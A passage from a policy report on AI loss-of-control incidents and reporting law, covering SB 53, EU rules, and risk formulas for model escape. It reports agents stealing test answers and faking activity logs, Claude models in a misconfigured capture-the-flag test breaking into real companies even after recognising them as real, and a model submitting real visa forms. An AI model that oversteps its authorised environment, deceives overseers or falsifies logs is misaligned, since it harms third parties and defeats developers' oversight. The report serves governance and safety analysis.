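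In its first statement about the attack, updated in late July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause included the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which had no restart date. On August 26, OpenAI was still holding back that run while slowly restarting other work under tighter controls.

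### Claude models in outside test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organizations, and the earliest dated from April.

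All six involved "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, there was in fact a live connection. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

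- **Claude Opus 4.7** took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four of its runs it recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. It had considered early on that this might be a real attack but reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated.
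- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody intended harm, but Anthropic had told the models to attack something, and they attacked the wrong targets. Whether they evaded anyone is much less clear than in OpenAI's case, because the open connection left them no barrier to get around and the instructions didn't limit where they could look for the flag. The evasion pathway probably doesn't apply if "evading" is read narrowly, but it might on a broader reading, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew where the models were operating. The autonomous-conduct pathway fits better, since no one was supervising the cyberattacks as they happened.

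In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributes them to both. It names two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep its original belief, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. The evidence supports the later description, because a bad connection explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that one was real.

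A capability threshold would have been of little use. Anthropic found that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not need complex vulnerabilities. The danger came mainly from what the EU code calls affordances, in this case an internet connection and the absence of the usual safeguards. In its accounts of the incidents, Anthropic does not mention any threshold that had flagged the danger.

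Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its review. It later resumed its internal tests with monitoring that can block escape attempts as they happen, and then let outside partners resume theirs under new rules. The partners must confirm that an environment is sealed and that each task is solvable, and must watch the runs in real time. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

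That last rule could also affect how the law applies. A model that goes online after someone wrongly described its environment to it has not disobeyed anyone. If it goes online after being told not to, it has plainly gone outside its developer's control, and a regulator could more easily call this evasion.

### Real visa applications from a practice task

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model had the task of filling out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The incident did not involve an attack. The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

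The model acted on a system outside the test, which nobody had told it to do. But the website was open to the public and the model was trying to complete its assignment, so it is hard to call this evasion. It also did almost no harm. The event would not have met any threshold either, because filling out a form is not a dangerous ability. Anthropic still reported it to the federal government, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

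In the more serious cases, too, models looked for another way to finish a task that was broken or nearly impossible. The models at Hugging Face could not solve their tasks, and the Claude models went online after failing to reach their fictional targets. None of the companies' accounts describes a model pursuing power for its own sake, although some of OpenAI's agents started collecting access and credentials for the group instead of working on their own tasks.

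### A hypothetical theft with a hijacked tool

In a hypothetical case of misuse, by contrast, people intend harm throughout. Thieves might spend months breaking into a cryptocurrency exchange, hijack an AI tool that the exchange uses in its operations, and use it to steal $2 billion.

The loss is twice the statutory floor, but it is hard to fit into any of the pathways. The tool left its user's control only because the thieves took it over, which is more like having model weights stolen than like a model evading control. If the thieves direct the tool closely, a human is overseeing the theft, even if a criminal one, and the autonomous-conduct pathway probably doesn't apply. That pathway would fit better if the thieves left the tool to carry out the theft by itself.

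It would also matter which model the tool used and how much of the work the tool did. If the tool only helped the thieves find a password and they did the rest by hand, the model's developer could argue that the model had not materially contributed to the loss.

A misuse threshold for cybersecurity might not flag this danger, even though a human misuser is involved. The thieves may gain more from the tool's access inside the exchange than from its abilities, and a fairly weak model with the same permissions could be just as useful to them.

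| Question | Hugging Face | Claude incidents | Visa applications | Hijacked tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a human intend harm? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Had someone told the model to attack? | Yes, within the test | Yes, a fictional target | No | Yes, the thieves |
| Whose control did it leave? | OpenAI's | Arguably Anthropic's, through an open connection | Nobody's, in the sense of evasion | The exchange's, because the thieves took over |
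| How large was the harm? | Data and credentials; cost not stated | Data and credentials at three organizations; cost not stated | Almost none | $2 billion |
| Was it a critical safety incident? | State official: no; legally arguable | Apparently not | Almost certainly not | Probably not, unless it fits a pathway |
| Which developer threshold had flagged it? | None named | None named | None would apply | Possibly none |

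### Whether OpenAI had to report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, which quotes the testimony, found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. A spokesperson for the office said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

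Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that had not occurred, which left only deception of the developer. They considered the conditions for that one by one:

- **Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but the facts public in July did not establish whether they had hidden what they were doing.
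- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking within a controlled environment and not deception or a real attack. Their reading is closer to the wording, which excludes only tests meant to produce the deceptive behavior itself.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They thought this would be the hardest condition to meet, since a break-in with limited losses and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

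Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their investigation on August 26. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception of the developer. On the same day, OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and described it as evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. After saying this, it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the event did not demonstrate a material increase in risk.

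But Snow had testified two weeks earlier. California's 15-day deadline had passed on August 4, counting from July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. OpenAI presumably knew more than the public by then, but the timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. The duty to report depends on facts, such as whether a model was deceptive, that often emerge only through the kind of inquiry a report should prompt.

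The state might have learned about the attack from OpenAI's confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments, but the public record does not show whether the summaries included it. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since the bill's reportable incidents included autonomous conduct that no user had requested. But OpenAI could still have argued that the event did not demonstrably increase the risk.

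In Europe, OpenAI did tell the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this disclosure with the doubts about the US state laws.

### Investigation after a report

Even a mandatory report might not have revealed much. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. LaRoche adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, a September 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

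This gap matters more for loss of control than for most accidents. A regulator deciding whether a model deceived its developer needs the model's written reasoning, its actions and the system logs, and has to know whether the model altered any of them. If the developer deletes these records during an ordinary cleanup, nobody may be able to settle the question later. For example, when OpenAI's staff rebuilt the affected software in early July, they also cleared the first message board, before those leading the response realized it was important.

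OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate under terms it set. They examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had responded. The groups could therefore describe the models' behavior in some detail, but not how the company handled its early warnings.

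GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules don't reliably lead to reports, independent investigations or lessons for the rest of the industry. The public learned about the recent incidents from AI companies, breached companies, researchers and government testers. GovAI adds that the European rules, under which OpenAI notified the authorities, don't require an independent external investigation either.

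Other officials have used existing powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Tech Policy Press reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on August 24 under consumer-protection law, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. These inquiries can force a company to produce evidence, but they begin only after an incident becomes public, so they cannot replace a duty to report.

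### Proposals to change the rules

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody gets hurt. They would also add events that reveal something unexpected, such as advanced hacking ability or a failed security measure, whether or not anyone can prove deception. Developers could send a simple notice first and the details later, and most reports could be periodic. An agency could adjust the list of reportable events as it learns which ones matter.

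Their approach would have covered the Hugging Face attack and almost certainly the Claude incidents. Anthropic's June framework would not clearly have covered the Claude incidents, since nobody was hurt and no weights left the company. The visa applications are a harder case because they revealed an unexpected failure, but a rule broad enough to include them might produce a great many reports. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) said in late September that companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for.

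After the visa disclosure, the White House's new AI task force made a broad request, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned an official to design a disclosure process. Hoefer adds that federal agencies published voluntary guidance on responding to incidents during training and related work.

Another objection is that all these rules concern frontier developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should also cover open models and the agents people build from them. They cite a June demonstration at the University of Toronto in which models that anyone can run on their own hardware powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Nobody can rely on a developer to report what such a worm does, because the developer may not know it exists.

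California published its own recommendations on November 18. The September executive order behind them revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
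- Developers would report more kinds of safety incidents and maintain verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

Independent testing during development might have helped most, since it would cover models that a company never releases. The shutdown power would probably have made less difference, because by the time anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was already stopping the tests. A state can order a shutdown only if officials learn of the danger while it is ongoing, so the usefulness of that power depends heavily on the reporting rules.

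The proposal to expand reporting leaves the legislature to decide whether an escape should count when it hurts nobody, which is the hardest drafting question. None of the recommendations is law yet. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

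## Whether defining the risk by its outcome works better

Outcome framing means defining a risk by the harm that results, whoever or whatever causes it, instead of by an actor or a capability. California's definition of catastrophic risk already does this in part, since it counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage regardless of anyone's motives. The argument for using outcome framing more widely has four premises:

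1. The law aims to prevent catastrophic harm, whoever or whatever causes it.
2. Misuse thresholds miss harm that involves no human misuser.
3. Autonomy thresholds and AI research thresholds measure the means of doing harm, not the harm itself.
4. Lawmakers can define an outcome without naming an actor.

The conclusion that outcomes should define catastrophic risk could apply to the definition in the statute or to the thresholds at which developers add safeguards. The argument is considerably stronger for the statute, because a developer has to apply its thresholds before any harm has happened.

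### Testing the premises

Prevention is only part of SB 53's purpose. In AGORA's copy of the act, the legislature states that it intends "to create more transparency" and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the act as a way to generate evidence for later policies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the act does not require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they find in a released model, although they must follow their own frameworks.

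The definition also depends partly on who causes the harm, because it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully used a model in a military operation and 60 people died, the harm would exceed the act's threshold, but the act would not cover it. The premise still holds in a weaker form, since the act is meant to help people prevent catastrophes and mostly ignores the intentions behind them.

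Misuse thresholds miss harm without a misuser almost by definition, and adding an outcome to a threshold does not necessarily fix this. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as outcome-oriented because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". They classify OpenAI's as capability-oriented, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. But Google DeepMind's threshold still measures uplift, which is help to an attacker. To cover loss of control, a threshold has to specify the harm without requiring an attacker.

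Autonomy and AI research thresholds measure means rather than outcomes, but that can be a sensible shortcut. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers commonly use capability as a proxy for risk. The proxy works fairly well for biological weapons, because it is safe to assume that somebody wants one and lacks the skill to make it. No similar assumption holds for loss of control, because a model could have the ability to escape for years and never use it.

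It is easy to define an outcome without an actor, as "more than 50 people" does, but harder to decide which disasters belong in a law about AI. If legislators deleted only the three pathways, the definition would cover the rail company whose model postponed brake inspections while following instructions, the engineer who mistyped a chemical dose, and the thief who steers a stolen model through a cyberattack. It might also cover a hospital group that injures 51 patients in one day because a model made an arithmetic error in a dosing table. Medical and product liability law already deal with such accidents, and legislators may not want frontier developers to plan for every one.

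### The state laws as hybrids

The state laws combine three ways of defining a risk. The severity floor describes an outcome, and the pathways describe conduct. The duty to publish a framework describes ability, since it refers to thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly used the same phrase.

The statute requires both the floor and one of the three pathways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* misreads these as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, any evasion would count, however harmless, and so would any AI-related accident with enough victims.

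The definition already includes the outcome, so much of the gap is in the thresholds, which the laws let developers set. A developer can comply with thresholds that measure only capability and omit propensity. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 lets a company state that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Anterola and colleagues similarly note that the act does not hold developers to a common industry minimum. Deleting the pathways would widen the definition without changing any of this.

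### A chain of four probabilities

To see how much a capability threshold contributes, one can add a factor for access to the earlier formula for a model that tries to escape:

P(harm) = P(access) × P(attempt) × P(evasion) × P(severe result)

Access is the chance that people give the model the tools, permissions or connections it would need to do serious damage. The other three factors are as before, except that evasion now includes getting around controls without leaving the developer's systems. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. With invented values for one model over one year:

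0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.00005

That is 1 in 20,000. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure for the stages of a cyberattack and call it an AND gate, because every stage has to succeed. Each value already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying the values does not assume that the steps are independent. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that the evasion figure from a general test applies to the particular systems the model can reach.

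A single step can also contain alternatives. If a model could evade control by disabling a monitor or by deceiving a reviewer, and each method had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, close to the 0.2 in the example.

The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other three at their original values.

| Change | Annual chance of harm | Compared with the original |
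|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | – |
| Access falls from 0.5 to 0.05 because the company disconnects the model from its most sensitive systems | 0.000005 | One-tenth |
| Attempt rises from 0.01 to 0.1 because new training makes the model more willing to break rules | 0.0005 | 10 times |
| Evasion rises from 0.2 to 0.8 because the model becomes more capable | 0.0002 | 4 times |
| Severe result falls from 0.05 to 0.01 because operators install manual backups | 0.00001 | One-fifth |

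A capability threshold mainly concerns the third factor. It also bears somewhat on the fourth, because a more capable model could do more damage after evading control, but it gives very little information about the first two. A model that succeeded every time it tried would raise the original total fivefold, to 0.00025, while one that tried every time it had access would raise it a hundredfold.

The exact ratios depend on the invented values, but any factor already close to its maximum of 1 can't increase much. Capability thresholds are therefore most useful while evasion is still unlikely.

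In practice, one change can affect several factors. For example, companies tend to give more capable models more access. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* and found that turning on step-by-step reasoning made the models more capable but also increased their misaligned motives, such as seeking power.

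Experimental evidence also suggests that the factors multiply. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a study of 1,800 runs in which researchers varied the pressure on an agent to reach its goal, the strength of its constraints and its opportunity to act unsafely. Loss of control occurred only when constraints were weakened and the agent also had an opportunity, and it disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints. This pattern fits a product, which falls to zero when any factor does, rather than a sum of separate risks.

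The formula leaves out some harms that an outcome definition includes. The rail company's model never tried to evade anyone, so the formula gives zero for the derailment. A developer who defines the risk by its outcome would need a separate estimate for disasters that begin when a model obeys a bad instruction or makes an ordinary mistake.

### Measuring an outcome before it happens

One objection to defining the risk by its outcome is that nobody can count the victims of a disaster before it happens. A developer that waited for the fifty-first casualty to conclude that it had passed the threshold would be too late to prevent those casualties.

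Supporters of defining the risk by its outcome can reply that a risk is a forecast, and that other industries limit the probability of accidents they hope never to see. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting, cites a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants thought such figures would be hard to set for AI because the models are new, keep changing and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others responded that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

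Huang and colleagues' study is good evidence that some forecasting is possible. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then tested each model in 400 simulated cases, counting a case as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model did not catch it. The correlation between the combined score and a model's average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70% of the variation in failure rates between models. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

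Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two had similar capabilities. The researchers attribute the difference to evasion of monitoring.

The sample has only thirteen models, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5 or so. The researchers also built each scenario from the same kinds of behavior that the score measures, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a real disaster. The score does not include the access a company gives a model or the size of the resulting harm. The study suggests that developers can rank models by some of the middle factors, but a ranking is not enough to calculate a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe.

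So developers still have to measure capabilities and propensities under an outcome definition, but the definition gives them a reason to measure all four factors instead of only the easiest one to test.

### Warning events below the floor

A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes the Hugging Face attack and the hypothetical $900 million escape, though regulators could learn from events like these. But a law can use one threshold to define catastrophic risk and a much lower one for incident reports. The state laws already do this, but they set the lower threshold badly by requiring an injury for most incidents.

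A lower floor would let regulators record evasions of control and use them to check the estimates for the first three factors, well before enough people had died to provide the same information. With the example values, the annual chance that the model evades control is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001, which is 20 times the chance of a catastrophe. If companies ran 5,000 such models, regulators could expect about five evasions a year but only one catastrophe every four years.

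Lawmakers would still need to define which events count. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) proposes counting an event as loss of control when an agent takes an action its operator has not authorized, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. This test excludes cases where an agent only considers a forbidden action or tries one that the system blocks. It still defines the risk by its outcome but requires a much less severe one, and an investigator can apply it without deciding what the model intended. However, it would count a great many trivial events unless the operator had set sensible limits on the agent's actions.

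Another approach is to count losses of every size instead of setting a floor. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems in use, multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that the failure causes harm and by the average severity of that harm. With a 1% chance of failure, a 20% chance of harm and an average loss of $900 million, the expected loss is $1.8 million. Under the state laws, a loss of $900 million is below the floor and one of $1.1 billion is above it, but under *R-BED* the two produce similar expected losses at the same probabilities. *R-BED* is not presented as a validated way to forecast losses, and it avoids putting a price on deaths.

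### Gradual losses and the "single incident"

The state laws count only harm from a single incident, but people may also lose control gradually. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts decisive events, which give investigators a clear starting point, with harm that develops through many separate uses and decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over important social systems even without any single transformative advance in AI.

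Lawmakers could delete the words "single incident", as the June draft of the Great American AI Act did, but the damage floor would then be very easy to exceed. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased the total by 0.2% would add $1 billion in a year. In their illustrative calculation for a model that can carry out a complete network attack, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be under public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They caution that an annual total is not the same quantity as California's single-incident figure.

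A better solution might be to add losses together only when they share a cause, such as one flaw in one model, and occur within a set period. That would cover 60 deaths in 60 hospitals over a year without counting every crime in which someone used a chatbot.

A definition based on deaths or property damage would not cover gradual disempowerment, which might involve neither. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is also contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people slowly lose influence. Lawmakers who found the scenarios convincing would still need to define a different outcome, because a casualty threshold does not measure people's influence.

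### Irreversible harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that existential risks must be prevented because nobody can learn from a failure that ends or permanently cripples civilization. This is a good objection to any rule that takes effect only after the harm. It applies less to the definition of catastrophic risk, since a "foreseeable and material risk" exists before anything goes wrong.

But a single floor puts very different outcomes in the same category. A 1 in 20,000 chance of 60 serious injuries is above the floor, and so is the same chance of humans permanently losing control of AI. The statute does not require a developer to treat the second as more urgent.

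Small annual chances also accumulate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models irreversible loss of control with a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^−0.12, or about 11%. In the example with four factors, 1,000 independent models, each with an annual chance of 0.00005, would accumulate a hazard of 0.5 in ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − e^−0.5, or about 39%, even though each developer could truthfully report a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year.

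After a blackout that killed 60 people, developers and regulators could make the next one less likely. They might not have that opportunity after an irreversible loss of control. Lawmakers who define the risk by its outcome could account for this by accepting a much lower probability of irreversible outcomes than of recoverable ones.

### Foreseeability and causation

If a model hides its abilities during testing, a developer may argue that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument is weak now that developers publicly describe tests for deliberate underperformance. Hidden abilities are at least as serious a problem for capability thresholds, which depend directly on test results.

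It is harder to judge whether the risk is material. If testers estimate a 0.2 chance of successful evasion but the true figure is 0.8, their estimate of the total risk is too low by a factor of four. If they estimate a 0.01 rate of attempts because the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, and the true rate is 0.5, their estimate is too low by a factor of 50.

SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. A developer whose model fooled competent testers would therefore probably not be liable for having called the risk low. That seems fair to the developer, but it also makes the quality of the tests very important, since an honest mistake may have no legal consequences.

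Causation raises a different problem, because disasters usually have several causes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's original RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. SB 53's "materially contribute" standard is easier to meet, especially when a customer's carelessness also played a part.

In one respect, causation is simpler for loss of control than for misuse. Courts often consider whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a misuse case, the terrorist might have succeeded without the model's help, whereas a model cannot evade control unless someone is running it.

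For most purposes under SB 53, the developer only has to assess in advance whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, and nobody has to prove causation afterward. Proof would matter much more under the SAFE AI Act's draft liability rule, because a court would have to decide who pays.

### Treating loss of control as the harm

One alternative to defining the risk by its outcome is to treat the loss of human control as a harm in itself, even if nobody gets hurt. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this position with the more common view that loss of control is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. In the safety engineering method the paper uses, a "loss" is the real-world result people want to prevent, and a "hazard" is a system condition that can lead to it. The state laws treat evasion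 roughly as a hazard, because it counts only when there is also a risk of deaths, injuries or damage.

If loss of control itself counts as the harm, the last factor drops out of the formula. In the example, the chance of the harm rises from 0.00005 to 0.001, and regulators don't have to predict what an escaped model would do. That is a considerable advantage if the loss of control is permanent, because people could no longer correct whatever the model did next.

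This approach can also cover systems that never resist anyone. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The rail company had lost much of its control before the derailment, so a regulator could have acted before any of the 70 passengers died.

The disadvantage is that the outcome-based approach depends heavily on how one defines control. The test in *The Missing Boundary* is precise, but it might miss the rail company, whose staff authorized the model's work. The European definition would probably include the company, but it might also include many organizations that depend on software they can't repair. A regulator would need to exclude the harmless cases, most naturally by considering how bad the consequences could be, which brings back the last factor.

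Restricting the definition to extreme cases solves that problem but delays action. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the strict definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. That definition is reasonable for emergency planners, but a developer that waited for an event to meet it would have few options left.

### Risk thresholds that guide capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that developers first set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

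The four-factor formula can show how this works. If the highest acceptable annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, or 0.00001, and the values for access, attempt and severe result are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.05, the highest acceptable chance of evasion is:

0.00001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.04

The developer would then set its capability threshold at the point where 4% of evasion attempts succeed. Anyone who disagreed with the threshold could see which number to dispute. An absolute limit also avoids a moving baseline, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns can gradually normalize intolerable risks.

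But the threshold is only as accurate as the other estimates. If the chance of an attempt is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the threshold falls from 4% to 0.4%, and if it is 0.001, the threshold rises to 40%. The developer can barely measure this chance, so it would be setting a precise capability threshold from an unreliable estimate.

Developers have mostly not made this connection between risk and capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it does not explicitly link its definition of severe harm to its capability thresholds. MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to end in disaster, challenges developers who think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Part of the difficulty is that the field has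 no settled method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and that there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them.

The most detailed later attempt, by Anterola and colleagues, produced uneven results. For cyberattacks, they estimate the added harm with the usual uplift calculation, then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to set a numerical limit. For AI research, they use the rate of progress instead of expected harm. They mention that automated research could make loss of control worse, but they do not model loss of control separately.

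Even their cyber threshold does not depend on the harm estimate. They set its lowest level at the ability to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, because no model had done so before 2026. They say this level would still be justified if their dollar figures changed. The threshold is therefore robust to changes in the estimate, but a change in capability sets it, and the outcome mainly explains why it matters.

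Their cyber model would also need changes to apply to loss of control. It treats internal use as much safer than public release, which makes sense when the danger comes from outside attackers. With an AI model that might undermine its own developer, internal use could be more dangerous than release, because the AI may then have access to its own weights, the code that monitors it, and its successors.

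### Assuming a hostile model

Some developers already treat the model as a possible adversary. They could go further and assume that it is hostile, as a locksmith assumes a burglar, so that they don't have to estimate its propensity. In the formula, this means setting the chance of an attempt to 1:

0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005

The annual chance of catastrophe becomes 1 in 200, a hundred times the original estimate. This figure is deliberately pessimistic and is meant for planning, not forecasting. Its main advantage is that a model cannot lower it by behaving well during tests. The developer still has to test whether the model could evade its controls, though, and the model might hide that ability.

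The assumption can greatly increase the work a developer must do. To keep the annual chance below 1 in 100,000 with the same access and consequences, the developer would need to reduce the chance of evasion to 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. A common statistical rule is that if no attempt succeeds in *n* independent tests, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.0004 would therefore take about 7,500 tests without a success, compared with 75 for the 4% threshold. Reducing the model's access might be much easier.

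Under this assumption, making a model more trustworthy also doesn't change its planning figure. If one model tries to escape in 1 in 100 situations and another in 1 in a million, both have the same figure, so the developer has less reason to prefer the safer one. The assumption could also lead to permanent restrictions on very capable models, even if they never misbehaved.

Defining the risk by its outcome also doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attempt. The table compares this approach with two others on cases from earlier in the report. It omits risk thresholds because a developer could set them for any of these outcomes.

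| Case | Outcome definition without pathways | Loss of control as the harm | Hostile-model assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rail company's obedient model causes 70 deaths | Covers it | Probably covers it, even before the derailment | Does not help, because the model never resists |
| An engineer mistypes a chemical dose and a model obeys | Covers it if enough people are hurt | Probably does not cover it | Does not help |
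| An escaped copy sits on a rented server and does nothing | Covers it only if there is a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm | Covers it | Designed to prevent it |
| A model evades its developer for an afternoon and does $2 billion of damage | Covers it | Depends on whether a temporary loss counts | Designed to prevent it |

A developer could combine the hostile-model assumption with the method that Koessler and colleagues propose. The developer would define acceptable risk in terms of outcomes, set the initial probability of an attempt at 1, and lower it only on the basis of evidence about the model's propensity that outsiders could check. The developer would then bear the burden of proof but still benefit from building a model that is less likely to misbehave. The rail company would need separate rules, such as keeping enough trained staff to run the trains by hand.
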